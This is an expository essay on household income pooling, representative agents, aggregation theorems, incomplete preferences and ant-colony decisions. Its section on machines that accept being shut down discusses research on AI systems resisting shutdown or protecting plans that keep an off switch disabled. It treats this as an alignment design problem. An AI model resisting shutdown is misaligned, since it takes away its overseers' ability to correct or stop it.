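It is hard to test income pooling by comparing couples in which the wife earns more with couples in which she earns less. A woman with a well-paid job may need more clothes for work, so she might spend more on clothing even if she and her husband pooled all their income. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, looked instead at a change in British policy. Until 1977, parents received a tax allowance for children, which usually raised the father's take-home pay. By 1979, the government had phased this out and replaced it with child benefit, a tax-free payment to the mother. Fisher (2015), in *British tax credit simplification, the intra-household distribution of income and family consumption*, puts the amount transferred at about 6% of an average household's spending.

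If couples pooled their income, the change should have made little difference to what they bought. Lundberg and her co-authors looked at clothes because a survey that records spending on men's, women's and children's clothes separately shows who benefits. They found that after the change, families spent more on women's and children's clothes relative to men's.

A follow-up study with the same main title, *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Hotchkiss, 2005), cast doubt on the explanation. Hotchkiss reproduced the rise in spending on women's clothes relative to men's, but found a similar rise among childless couples, who never received the payment. Something else, such as a change in fashion or prices, might therefore have affected everyone. When Hotchkiss used the childless couples as a comparison group, the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

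Jennifer Ward-Batts reexamined the question in 2008 with data on individual households. Fisher reports that her estimates imply the reform raised spending on women's clothes by about 22% and cut spending on men's clothes by about 43%. She found no similar shift among childless couples. The 1970s evidence therefore still counts against pooling, though less decisively than the original study suggested.

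Fisher studied a second reform, from 2003, which redirected a tax credit from the father's wages to whichever parent the couple named as the children's main carer, usually the mother. He compared low-income couples, who received most of this money, with middle-income couples, who received little. This time, the estimated increases in spending on clothes, 14.5% for women's and 4.7% for men's, were not distinguishable from zero. But spending on gambling fell by about a third, and spending on home improvements rose steeply from an average of only £1.31 a week. Fisher suggests that clothes had become so cheap that couples no longer argued about them. That may be right, but 62% of the households recorded no spending on men's clothes in the survey week, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. He also tested 14 kinds of spending, so one or two might have changed by chance.

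In an earlier working paper with the same title, Fisher (2014) discusses Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt's theory that couples come to behave as if they pooled their income as men and women become more equal. On that theory, a household can become more like a single consumer without its members' tastes converging. Fisher thinks the changes in 2003 are evidence that couples in Britain did not yet behave this way.

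Paying a benefit to the mother does not guarantee that it will be spent on the children. *Who benefits from child benefit* examined changes in the size of child benefit over a later period of more than 20 years, when the system was stable. The study estimated that parents spent as much as half of each extra dollar of the benefit on alcohol. The effect appeared only when the change was unexpected, and the researchers infer that parents protect their children's consumption from surprises and absorb the gains and losses themselves.

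Pollak, who co-wrote the 1997 study, has also written that such payments have received more attention than their importance in family budgets warrants. Economists now often estimate directly how couples divide their money. *Gender inequality in expenditure Great Britain 1978 to 2019* (2025), for example, uses purchases of men's and women's clothes to estimate women's share of a household's adult spending, a quantity that does not exist in a model with a single representative consumer.

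### Adding up two shoppers

Even if every household behaved like a perfect single consumer, a country of households might not. Suppose Alice and Bob buy only wine and bread. Alice always spends 20% of her income on wine, and Bob always spends 60% of his. Prices stay the same, and their incomes always add up to $200.

| | Alice's income | Bob's income | Alice's spending on wine | Bob's spending on wine | Total spending on wine |
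|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes | $100 | $100 | $20 | $60 | $80 |
| Alice is richer | $150 | $50 | $30 | $30 | $60 |

A single consumer with $200 would spend the same amount on wine in both rows, because nothing that consumer responds to has changed. So no utility function can produce both totals.

Even when people have identical tastes, their total demand can depend on how income is divided among them. Suppose Alice and Bob each spend their first $100 on bread and half of anything above that on wine. If they split $200 equally, they buy no wine, but if Alice has $150 and Bob has $50, she spends $25 on it. William Gorman showed in 1953 that for total demand to depend only on prices and total income, everyone must spend an additional dollar in the same way, whether they are rich or poor. Bob may buy a fixed amount more wine than Alice, but if he spends 30 cents of his next dollar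 on it, so must she. Almost nobody believes that real people meet this condition.

A weaker condition is enough if each person's share of total income never changes. If Alice and Bob each always have half the income, together they spend 40% of the total on wine at any prices, like one consumer with tastes halfway between theirs. But that consumer would need different tastes if the income were divided differently.

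### How strange total demand can be

Sometimes a group's total purchases do not look like the choices of any rational consumer. In the next example, Alice and Bob each have $24 to spend. Alice mainly wants wine and buys more bread when she can afford it, while Bob mainly wants bread and buys more wine when he can afford it.

| | Wine $2, bread $1 | Wine $1, bread $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice buys | 11 bottles, 2 loaves | 10 bottles, 7 loaves |
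| Bob buys | 7 bottles, 10 loaves | 2 bottles, 11 loaves |
| Total | 18 bottles, 12 loaves | 12 bottles, 18 loaves |

Alice and Bob are each consistent, but their combined purchases are not. Alice could have bought her first basket at the second prices for $15, so she evidently prefers the second basket, which she could not afford at the first prices. Bob prefers his first basket for the same kind of reason. At the first prices, the pair spent $48 on 18 bottles and 12 loaves, when 12 bottles and 18 loaves would have cost $42. At the second prices, they spent $48 on 12 bottles and 18 loaves, when the combination they had bought before would have cost $42. A single shopper who did this would be contradicting herself, much like the academic who traded her contracts in a circle.

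In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved results about excess demand, the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already own. If every consumer is of the textbook kind, total excess demand has three properties. It changes without jumps as prices change. Its total value is zero, because people can only spend what their possessions are worth. And it depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing. Debreu proved that there are no other restrictions at prices above a minimum, which can be as low as one likes. At those prices, any function with the three properties matches the total excess demand of some group of textbook consumers.

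An economy of rational people can therefore have many equilibria, and its prices may never settle at any of them. Kirman reports that two obvious extra assumptions about consumers don't rule this out. Mantel showed that much the same is true even if the share of spending each consumer devotes to each good doesn't depend on her income. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed that it is true even if everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income.

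These theorems are about what we can deduce from individuals' rationality, and they don't show that real markets behave wildly. Total demand may be orderly because of how people differ. Gary Becker gave an example in 1962. Suppose a million shoppers with equal incomes each choose at random among all the ways of dividing their money between wine and bread. On average they spend half on each at any prices, like one rational consumer who always splits her money equally. Kirman describes a more general result by Jean-Michel Grandmont, that total demand is orderly if people keep to their budgets and their demands are sufficiently spread out.

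Becker's crowd is an awkward case for the standards of agency. It does rather well by Dennett's standard, because treating it as one consumer predicts how its total purchases will respond to prices. The description is not trivial, since it rules out most possible responses. Yet nothing in the crowd wants to spend half its money on wine. Kirman says the single agent one can derive in the limit from Grandmont's result represents the people in the economy "in no meaningful way". List and Pettit would say the crowd is not an agent, because no states of its own motivate its purchases.

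### A representative that disagrees with everyone

Kirman concluded in 1992 that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial". His most practical objection applies Lucas's argument to the representative agent itself, which that argument had helped to popularise. Suppose an economist fits a representative consumer to Alice and Bob when each has $100, and then the government moves $50 from Bob to Alice. The model predicts that they will still spend $80 on wine, because their total is still $200, but they actually spend $60. To fit the new spending, the economist would have to change the representative's tastes, even though Alice's and Bob's tastes are the same as before. Many policies deliberately affect some people more than others, so this problem will often arise.

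Kirman also warns against using the representative's preferences to decide what is good for people. In 1984 Michael Jerison constructed an example in which a representative consumer reproduces a population's total purchases at all prices but prefers situation A to situation B, while every actual consumer prefers B to A. This is possible because the representative ranks total quantities, whereas each person cares about her own share of them. The representative's preferences are a safer guide if somebody redistributes income after every price change to maximise a fixed measure of social welfare, because the preferences then match that measure. Samuelson imagined families doing something like this, but no government does it for a country.

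*Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (Jerison, 2006) shows that the disagreement can be large. In one example, the price of a good doubles, and the actual consumers need 56% more income than the representative does to compensate them for the increase. Gaps this large require a good that the representative buys more of when its price rises, which is rare, and Jerison argues that the gaps are probably small in most macroeconomic uses. This weakens the objection but doesn't justify the method, because an economist still has to study the individuals to know whether the gap is small in a particular case.

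Another objection is that when a model with one consumer fails a test, the fault may lie either in the theory of how people behave or in the assumption that there is only one of them. In the United States, total consumption reacts less to changes in income than it would if one far-sighted consumer were planning it. Economists tried to explain this by giving the consumer more elaborate expectations about the distant future. Kirman prefers Richard Clarida's model, in which people of different ages all save for retirement in the ordinary way. Total consumption in this model is as smooth as in the real figures, even though each person's behavior is simple.

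### Weights that depend on who owns what

Takashi Negishi's 1960 result is a better defence of the representative agent than the claim that everyone is alike. He showed that, under standard assumptions, a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everybody's utilities. This sum has the same mathematical form as Harsanyi's, but no one has to choose the weights. A person's weight is larger the less an additional dollar is worth to her in equilibrium, so, other things equal, rich people count for more. *Weighted utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the market* describes this as a principle of "one dollar one vote".

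In the first example, Alice spends 20% of her income on wine and Bob spends 60% of his. Suppose their utilities are logarithmic, there are 100 bottles of wine and 100 loaves of bread in the world, and at first Alice owns all the wine and Bob owns all the bread.

| | Price of a bottle, in loaves | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Representative's spending on wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice owns the wine, Bob the bread | 0.75 | 43% | 57% | 43% |
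| Alice owns the bread, Bob the wine | 0.50 | 67% | 33% | 33% |

In the first row, Alice's wine is worth 75 loaves and Bob has 100 loaves, so she has 43% of the total wealth. With these utilities, this share is also her weight. If they swap possessions, Bob becomes poorer, and since he is the one who likes wine, its price falls. The representative agents in the two rows have different tastes, even though the two people, their tastes and the total quantities are the same.

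As long as ownership stays put, however, the representative makes real predictions. Suppose half the wine in the first row is lost. A consumer who always spends 43% of her money on wine would pay twice as much for each remaining bottle, or 1.5 loaves, and this is also the price at which Alice and Bob would trade. In this example, the weights stay the same because of the particular utilities. George Constantinides showed in 1982 that something similar holds much more widely if markets are complete, meaning that people can trade a contract for every possible event. Alice and Bob can then insure each other before they know how much wine there will be, and the resulting division maximises one weighted sum, with the same weights, whatever happens. Economists can therefore use a single consumer to explain the prices of shares and bonds even when investors differ. (Some writers have made a separate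 claim, that members of a group would create a representative agent by signing contracts with one another.)

Jackson and Yariv show that a representative consumer may still be unlike anyone in the population. Suppose Alice and Bob share a reward, and economists measure their relative risk aversion, which is how strongly each dislikes gambling a given fraction of it. Alice's is 0.2 and Bob's is 0.8, whatever the size of the reward. If the representative's utility is the plain average of theirs, its risk aversion is 0.5 for a reward of $1 but only 0.24 for a reward of $100. The representative therefore becomes less risk-averse as the reward grows, though neither Alice nor Bob does. Jackson and Yariv also prove that when each person consumes her own share, a representative can have a utility function of the same family as the members' only if utility rises linearly with consumption, which means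 there is no aversion to risk.

Jackson and Yariv's title is stronger than their theorem. Constantinides does not require the representative consumer to resemble the people it stands for, so both results are correct. But Jackson and Yariv's result does count against what macroeconomists usually do, which is to give their single consumer a familiar utility function and take its risk aversion or patience from studies of individuals.

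### Macroeconomics since Kirman

Many macroeconomists now work without a representative agent, but standard textbook models of monetary policy still contain one representative household. This household plans over an endless future and can borrow freely, so it would save all of a government cheque if it expected to repay the money in later taxes. Many real people are short of cash and spend at least part of such a cheque, so a model with one household predicts the effects of the cheques poorly.

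In newer models, households differ in income and savings, and they cannot fully insure themselves against losing their jobs. In an influential example by Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante (2018), a cut in interest rates increases spending mostly by raising employment and wages, because many households have little cash to hand and spend additional income quickly. In a model with one household, a cut increases spending almost entirely by making saving less attractive.

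Treating all households as a single consumer sometimes works nearly as well as modelling their differences. In 1998 Per Krusell and Anthony Smith built a model in which households faced unemployment they could not insure against and ended up with different amounts of wealth. They found that average wealth alone could forecast the whole economy's path almost perfectly. The households that owned most of the wealth saved nearly the same fraction of an additional dollar, so Gorman's condition nearly held among the households that mattered most for total savings. A representative agent may therefore predict a country's investment well but be a poor guide to what happens when the government sends everyone a cheque.

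Economists also treat many consumers as one outside macroeconomics. Lozada points out that when they estimate demand for antitrust cases, which may require a court or regulator to judge whether a merger would raise prices, they commonly assume that the restrictions on one consumer's demand also apply to the demand of many. One of those restrictions, Slutsky symmetry, failed for two-person households in the Canadian data.

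## Markets and committees in which every member has a veto

Alice's and Bob's combined purchases of wine and bread looked like those of a shopper with circular preferences, whom a dealer could money-pump. But a dealer could not money-pump Alice and Bob, because each turns down any trade that would leave them worse off, so no series of trades can make either of them poorer by their own standards. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that markets belong to a wider class of systems that nobody can money-pump but that have no utility function, and that all such systems behave like committees in which every member has a veto. Four years later he changed his mind about what the members of such a committee would do.

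### A committee that orders pizza

Wentworth imagines a committee that holds a pizza and swaps it for another only if no member objects. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. The committee will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with either topping for one with both. But it won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or vice versa.

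Nobody can money-pump this committee by leading it through a series of swaps that ends with its original pizza and less money. Such a series would leave at least one member worse off, and that member would have vetoed one of the swaps.

Refusing to swap in either direction is different from ranking two pizzas equally. Someone who was exactly indifferent between mushroom and pepperoni would happily give up the mushroom pizza for one with extra pepperoni. The committee would not, since its mushroom lover gains nothing from extra pepperoni. This is why it has no utility function. Mushroom would need the same utility as pepperoni and also the same utility as extra pepperoni, so the two pepperoni pizzas would have equal utilities, but the committee prefers the second. (Wentworth's own example leaves out the extra pepperoni, which weakens it. With only his four pizzas, one could assign 0 to plain,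 1 to either topping and 2 to both.)

The committee's preferences also don't fully determine its behaviour. If it has no pizza yet and has to order either mushroom or pepperoni, it could choose either one.

### How many members it takes

On a graph with the pepperoni lover's utility on the horizontal axis and the mushroom lover's on the vertical axis, the four pizzas form a square. Plain pizza is at the bottom left, pepperoni at the bottom right, mushroom at the top left, and the pizza with both toppings at the top right. The committee accepts any move right, up or both, and rejects any move that goes left or down. Switching from pepperoni to mushroom moves up and to the left, so the pepperoni lover vetoes it.

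The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of axes that such a drawing needs, which here is two. If someone always wanted more toppings but would never swap one for another, drawing their preferences would take one axis per topping, so ten members could represent those preferences over all 1,024 combinations of ten toppings.

Wentworth claims more generally that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over finitely many options, provided that they contain no circles. Suppose we draw an arrow from each option to every option the agent prefers to it. If the agent leaves two options, X and Y, unranked, we can add an arrow from X to Y without completing a circle, because a circle would need a path of arrows from Y back to X, and then the agent would already have ranked them. Since there are no circles, we can put the options in a line so that every arrow points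 forwards, and that line is one member's ranking. Adding an arrow from Y to X instead gives a second member's ranking. Both members share all the agent's preferences, but they disagree about X and Y. Once every unranked pair has two such members, the whole committee agrees on exactly the swaps that the agent would make.

Wentworth took this as theoretical support for the idea that people consist of subagents that negotiate with one another, but the support is fairly weak. The committee description fits any preferences that aren't circular. It also doesn't identify the members, because several different committees can produce the same choices, and the order dimension gives only the smallest number of members needed. *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, by the economist Mandler (2025), explains the same behaviour without subagents. It traces incomplete preferences to people who think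 that more than one utility function would be a reasonable basis for a decision. When these functions conflict, the person reaches no verdict, and will give up a unit of one good only for a large amount of another. She may just be unsure how to weigh two considerations, without having a separate part that wants each one.

### Why a market's choices depend on its history

A market has real members with their own wants. Each member can veto changes to their own goods, and needs no other veto if they care only about those goods.

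Such a market can lack stable preferences. In the previous section's example, a bottle of wine ended up worth 0.75 loaves when Alice started with the wine and Bob with the bread, but only 0.5 loaves when they started the other way round. If a stranger then offered 0.6 loaves for a bottle, both would refuse in the first case, and either would sell in the second.

The two cases differ only in how much of the wealth belongs to each person, which Wentworth calls hidden state. Trades and bets shift wealth between people, so a market's response to an offer depends on its history. He compares the market to a traveller who prefers New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. Her preferences are consistent if "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" count as two separate states. She can't go directly from one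 to the other, so she has no preference between them. Similarly, a market never moves by itself from one distribution of wealth to another, because whoever stood to lose would refuse.

### The deals that members could make

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to this argument in conversation with Wentworth. He said that a market's preferences should be described in terms of who gets what, not just the totals, so the distribution of wealth is no longer hidden. Wentworth answered that the market would still turn down good deals. Suppose it gets two offers. One takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, and the other takes two mushrooms from Bob and gives Alice three peppers. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although together they would give Alice two extra peppers and leave Bob with what he started with. Soares replied that clever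 people would accept both offers, and Alice would give Bob one of her two extra peppers.

This persuaded Wentworth. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, worked out the argument with another pizza example, in which the two members are the authors themselves, John Wentworth and David Lorell:

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
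| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David hold one pizza. They occasionally get offers to swap it for another, and accept only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and making both swaps would get them from mushroom to pepperoni.

Before any offers arrive, John and David sign a contract. John promises not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, which leaves him 1 worse off and David 2 better off. David promises not to veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, which leaves him 1 worse off and John 2 better off. If each swap happens once, both end up better off by 1. The pair now has a complete ranking, with sausage at the top, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

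### Why the contract has to be random

The two swaps may not come up equally often. Suppose David and John expect one offer on each of 40 evenings. On 10 evenings, they will have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other 30, they will have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni.

| | David's total gain | John's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | 0 |
| Both give up their vetoes | −10 | 50 |
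| John gives up his, David gives up his with probability 1/3 | 10 (expected) | 10 (expected) |

David would refuse to give up his veto with certainty, because he would lose his anchovies too often. Under the random contract, they draw lots when they sign it, and David loses his veto only if the draw goes against him. On average, they eat anchovies as often as they would have without a contract, and they eat pepperoni instead of mushroom on 10 evenings. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they don't need to know how strongly either of them feels about anchovies.

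Suitable probabilities exist for any mix of offers. If giving up both vetoes made anchovy less common, as it would here, the members could lower the probability that David gives up his veto until anchovy was exactly as common as before. If it made anchovy more common, they could lower John's probability instead.

Wentworth and Lorell then argue more generally that members can gain from such a contract whenever the group prefers one option to another and leaves both unranked against a third. Once no such trio is left, the options fall into sets of ties, and numbering these sets from worst to best gives a utility function. In the example, if David wins the draw and keeps his veto, pepperoni and anchovy remain unranked against each other, but both are now above mushroom. Giving them the same utility describes the pair well enough, as long as the group needs some small inducement to swap one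 for the other. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group of utility maximisers has an incentive to sign contracts until it becomes a single utility maximiser.

This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a ranking of pizzas isn't a ranking of gambles between them. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* points out that an expected utility maximiser also has to satisfy the independence axiom, and the contract doesn't guarantee that the pair will. Another commenter fills part of the gap with Harsanyi's theorem. If the pair does maximise expected utility, and is indifferent whenever both members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. With the numbers in the table, any positive weights give the contract's ranking as long as neither is more than twice the other. If David's weight is exactly double John's, pepperoni and anchovy tie, as they do when David keeps his veto.

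### When the contract fails

One commenter objects that the contract completes the pair's preferences only with some probability. Suppose both offers come on the same evening while they have a mushroom pizza. They accept the anchovy and then, with probability 2/3, David vetoes the pepperoni. If he does, they miss a guaranteed improvement, and John is worse off than when the evening began. Wentworth replies that the contract only has to show that some contract beats having none, so that a group with such gaps in its preferences could always do better. It was not meant to be the best contract. David could promise, for example, to give way whenever the anchovy pizza has just replaced a mushroom one.

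The reply seems right, and Critch and Russell's result about shared robots supports the same conclusion more firmly. If David and John have the same credences and can commit to any policy, including a randomised one, then every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. So they have a reason to act as one agent, provided that they can reach an agreement and enforce it.

Wentworth and Lorell admit that the argument may fail if the members have different beliefs. Suppose David expects 10 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 30 to swap anchovy for pepperoni, while John expects 30 of the first and 10 of the second. David will accept only a probability below 2/3 of losing his veto. John expects to lose 30 by giving up his veto, and even if David gave up his completely, John would expect to get back only 20. No pair of probabilities suits both of them. If their expectations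 were reversed, each would expect to gain 50 from giving up both vetoes completely, though at least one of them must be wrong. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might fix the argument, but the robot that settled such bets for its two owners had no single set of beliefs.

Contracts also take time and money to draw up, and David has a motive to exaggerate his love of anchovies if this would get him better terms. A commenter cites the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. If a buyer and a seller each know privately what something is worth to them, in general no voluntary arrangement can guarantee that every worthwhile sale goes through unless an outsider puts in money.

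Some losses can't be compensated later. In another commenter's example, John and David are dying on a desert island, and a boat may come that has room for only one of them. Neither will agree in advance to let the other be rescued. Both might accept a lottery for the place, but the loser would have little reason to keep his word.

### Is there money in arranging the contracts?

Wentworth and Lorell gave their post an alternative title for economists, "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences". The post challenges the view, held by most economists, that real markets have no representative agent. They argue that if a market doesn't already act like a single agent, someone could make money by arranging contracts that fill the gaps in its preferences, because its members would gain from those contracts.

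A commenter's example of such a business involves homeowners in the San Francisco Bay Area, who block one another's building projects. An entrepreneur could offer them a deal in which each agrees to give up, with some probability, the right to object to various projects, with the probabilities set so that everyone expects to gain. The entrepreneur would have to find out what each homeowner minded, convince them all that future offers would match the forecast, and stop anyone from going to court after an unlucky draw. If this cost more than the deal was worth, the gaps would remain and nobody would profit from closing them. Wentworth and Lorell expect most of the work to be designing contracts whose benefits are obvious to ordinary people.

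Their challenge makes most sense for risks that people can insure against. Constantinides's result, that a representative agent exists when people can trade a contract for every possible event, supports the alternative title. Finance companies earn money by inventing such contracts, but a contract may be missing because it would lose money. Few firms would insure workers fully against losing their jobs, for instance, because it is hard to tell bad luck from lack of effort, and people with full insurance have less reason to keep a job.

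A market can also lack a representative consumer when no gains from trade remain. In both versions of the wine example, Alice and Bob have already made every trade that would benefit them both. The two markets respond differently to the stranger only because wealth is distributed differently. Alice and Bob could have insured each other before they knew who would start with what. Afterwards, any contract that moved the market from one distribution to the other would make one of them poorer. A population's total purchases can therefore depend on how income is divided, as economists usually claim, even when no mutually beneficial trades are left.

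### A single agent with gaps in its preferences

David and John want to sign the contract because each has something to gain. It is less clear whether a single agent with the same gaps in its preferences has any reason to fill them. Wentworth and Lorell think it does, because otherwise it will sometimes make a dominated choice, one that leaves it with something worse than it could have had. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disagrees, arguing in the comments that this happens only to agents that consider one swap at a time and refuse anything they don't positively prefer.

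Thornley proposes instead that an agent look ahead and never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. Suppose an agent has a mushroom pizza and knows it can trade it for anchovy, then trade the anchovy for pepperoni. It prefers pepperoni to mushroom but doesn't rank anchovy against either. Keeping the mushroom pizza would be a mistake, because pepperoni is available, so the agent makes the first trade. It may then take the pepperoni or keep the anchovy, since neither is worse than mushroom. Now suppose the second trade would instead return the mushroom pizza and cost a dollar. An agent that chose freely between unranked options might make both trades and lose the dollar. Thornley's agent refuses the second trade, because having the mushroom pizza and one dollar less is worse than having kept the pizza at the start.

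Following this rule means considering options that are no longer available, and Gustafsson's money pumps depend on the assumption that a rational agent won't do that. But Thornley's claim is about how an AI system might behave, and a system could follow the rule whether or not philosophers consider that rational. The system also never has to choose something it likes less, unlike the academic with circular preferences, who could escape the dean only by sticking to a plan that at some point made her turn down a trade she wanted.

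The same rule would not quite save David and John from needing a contract, because a committee, unlike a single agent with the same preferences, has members who can lose out. The rule allows the pair to swap mushroom for anchovy and stop there, which leaves John worse off, so he would want David's promise first.

Wentworth replies that agents seldom know which offers are coming. Thornley then supposes that there is only a 50% chance that pepperoni will be offered after anchovy. The agent now chooses between mushroom and a gamble that yields anchovy or perhaps pepperoni, and it may have no preference between these, so either choice is allowed. A commenter objects that taking the gamble, and then the pepperoni if it comes, is never worse than keeping the mushroom and is sometimes better. On this view, an agent should prefer a gamble if it might give a better result and can't give a worse one,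 even if some of the results are unranked.

Thornley points out that this principle leads to circular preferences. Consider these four options:

- An anchovy pizza.
- A coin toss that gives anchovy minus a dollar on heads and mushroom plus a dollar on tails.
- A mushroom pizza.
- A coin toss that gives mushroom minus a dollar on heads and anchovy plus a dollar on tails.

If a dollar isn't enough to settle the choice between anchovy and mushroom, the principle ranks each option above the next, and the last above the first. For example, the anchovy pizza is better than the result of the first coin toss if the coin lands heads, and unranked against it if the coin lands tails. This seems a good reason to reject the principle, at least for anyone who thinks circular preferences are a defect.

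A better argument for filling the gaps uses two principles for choosing between gambles, which Francis and Gustafsson discuss in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Stochastic Dominance requires an agent to prefer a gamble that gives it better overall chances. Statewise Maximality allows it to choose a gamble that is guaranteed not to turn out worse than the alternative. The principles conflict over David and John's random contract. Overall, the contract turns some mushroom evenings into pepperoni evenings, so Stochastic Dominance requires an agent with the pair's preferences to prefer it. But on any one evening it replaces mushroom with anchovy, or anchovy with pepperoni, and that agent ranks neither swap. Statewise Maximality therefore allows the agent to turn the contract down. John and David don't face this puzzle, because each of them expects to gain.

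### Do the gaps survive?

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalizes Thornley's rule by adapting one that Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposed for single choices. Under Bradley's rule, an agent discards every option that is worse than another, along with any option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen applies this to whole plans and adds a tie-breaker that depends on which plans were available earlier. He proves that, even under uncertainty, an agent following his rule never carries out a plan when it knew of a better one, so gaps in its preferences don't force it into dominated choices.

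But an agent that keeps honouring its past choices might gradually start to behave as if it had no gaps in its preferences. Suppose it turns down a mushroom pizza in favour of an anchovy one, and is then unexpectedly offered a choice between the anchovy pizza and a mushroom pizza with less cheese. It has no preference between these, but the rule makes it keep the anchovy because it has already turned down a better mushroom pizza, so an observer would think it preferred anchovy.

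Petersen shows that this process has a limit if the options divide into classes, with every option ranked against the others in its class and against nothing outside it. Mushroom and pepperoni form one such class and anchovy another. The agent may stop choosing mushroom, but however many surprises it meets, it can still choose either pepperoni or anchovy. The result doesn't cover the full pizza table, because the five pizzas don't divide into such classes. Cheese is ranked against both mushroom and anchovy, which are unranked against each other.

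For an agent that knows what choices lie ahead, Petersen relies on an argument instead of a theorem. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay, and tomorrow it might go to the water. In the discussion under Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that what matters is how the agent behaves after it has set off, and from then on it acts like an agent with complete preferences. Both descriptions are accurate, but Wentworth's is more useful for predicting the rest of the mule's current walk, and Petersen's is more useful for thinking about where it might go next time.

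### Machines that accept being shut down

The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. He proposes training a system to have preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time. If the system were exactly indifferent about when people shut it down, the slightest advantage to running longer would give it a reason to resist. With a gap in its preferences, such an advantage would not give it that reason, so it should not give up anything to block the off switch or to press it. If Wentworth and Lorell's argument applies to single agents, the system could gain by filling the gap, and might then start to care about the switch. Thornley's rule and Petersen's theorems show that it need not fill the gap to avoid dominated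 choices. They don't show that it would keep the gap, and Thornley concedes that a system with gaps has no obvious reason to preserve them. Wentworth also worries that a system might pick a plan in which the switch stays off and then protect that plan. Petersen replies that other parts of Thornley's proposal are meant to prevent this. Thornley and his co-authors have since trained simple agents to choose at random between running for longer and shorter times, but those agents were not capable enough to rewrite their own preferences.

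## Ant colonies and simulated countries tested for agency

Biologists have changed the options or circumstances of ant colonies to see whether a colony responds as a single decision-maker would. Unlike arguments about which contracts a group's members would sign, such tests show how an actual group chooses.

*Temnothorax curvispinosus*, an ant of eastern North America, is so small that a colony of 50 to 200 can live in a nutshell. If the nest is badly damaged, the whole colony moves to a new one. Colonies prefer dark interiors, which suggest thick walls, and small entrances, which are easy to defend. *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies* (Edwards and Pratt, 2009) describes an experiment in which colonies chose between nests that each had only one of these features. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy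 Individuals*, nest A was dark with a large entrance, nest B was bright with a small one, and the 26 colonies split roughly evenly between them.

The experimenters then added a decoy, a third nest that was plainly worse than only one of the first two. For example, a nest like B but even brighter inside is worse than B but still has a better entrance than A. A chooser with a fixed ranking should ignore the decoy, so B should not become more popular, and the ratio of colonies choosing A to colonies choosing B should stay the same. People often fail this test, and so do honeybees and hummingbirds, which can start to prefer one of two equally good sources of nectar when a third, worse one appears. The researchers expected the colonies to fail too, but the decoys had no effect.

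This alone is modest evidence. If 26 colonies each choose once at even odds, chance typically moves the split by about ten percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, made the result more convincing by giving the same choice to isolated ants and to whole colonies. The isolated ants switched their preference between two nests after experiencing an unattractive decoy, while the colonies kept the same preference with or without the decoy.

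Ant colonies chose consistently even though individual ants did not, the reverse of the contract case, in which each judge had consistent views but the majority contradicted itself. The colony's preference therefore could not be worked out from what each ant would choose alone. Comparing colonies with lone ants is a little unfair to the ants, though, because workers rarely choose a nest alone and did not evolve to do so, as Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) point out in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*. Individual insects also don't always fall for decoys. Armand (2026), in *No evidence of a decoy effect in bees*, looked for the effect and did not find it.

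### Choosing without comparing

Pratt (2005), in *Behavioral mechanisms of collective nest-site choice by the ant Temnothorax curvispinosus*, found that colonies reject a mediocre nest if there is a good one nearby but accept it if the alternative is worse. A colony can respond to the alternatives even though hardly any ant needs to know about both nests.

An active minority of workers organises the move. A scout inspects a cavity and, if she accepts it, leads a nestmate there. The nestmate inspects it too and may fetch others. Scouts wait longer before recruiting to a poor nest, so a good one fills faster. Once the number of ants in one nest reaches a threshold, which biologists call a quorum, the scouts stop leading nestmates one by one and start carrying the rest of the colony there.

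The University of Bristol (2009) reported an experiment in which Elva Robinson and her colleagues fitted rock ants, a related species, with tiny radio tags. The colonies chose a good nest over a poor one even though the good one was nine times further away and very few ants compared the two. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) showed that colonies can do this without scouts hesitating, as long as each ant recruits if a nest meets her own standard and keeps searching if it doesn't. An ant that rejects the poor nest nearby may then find the good one.

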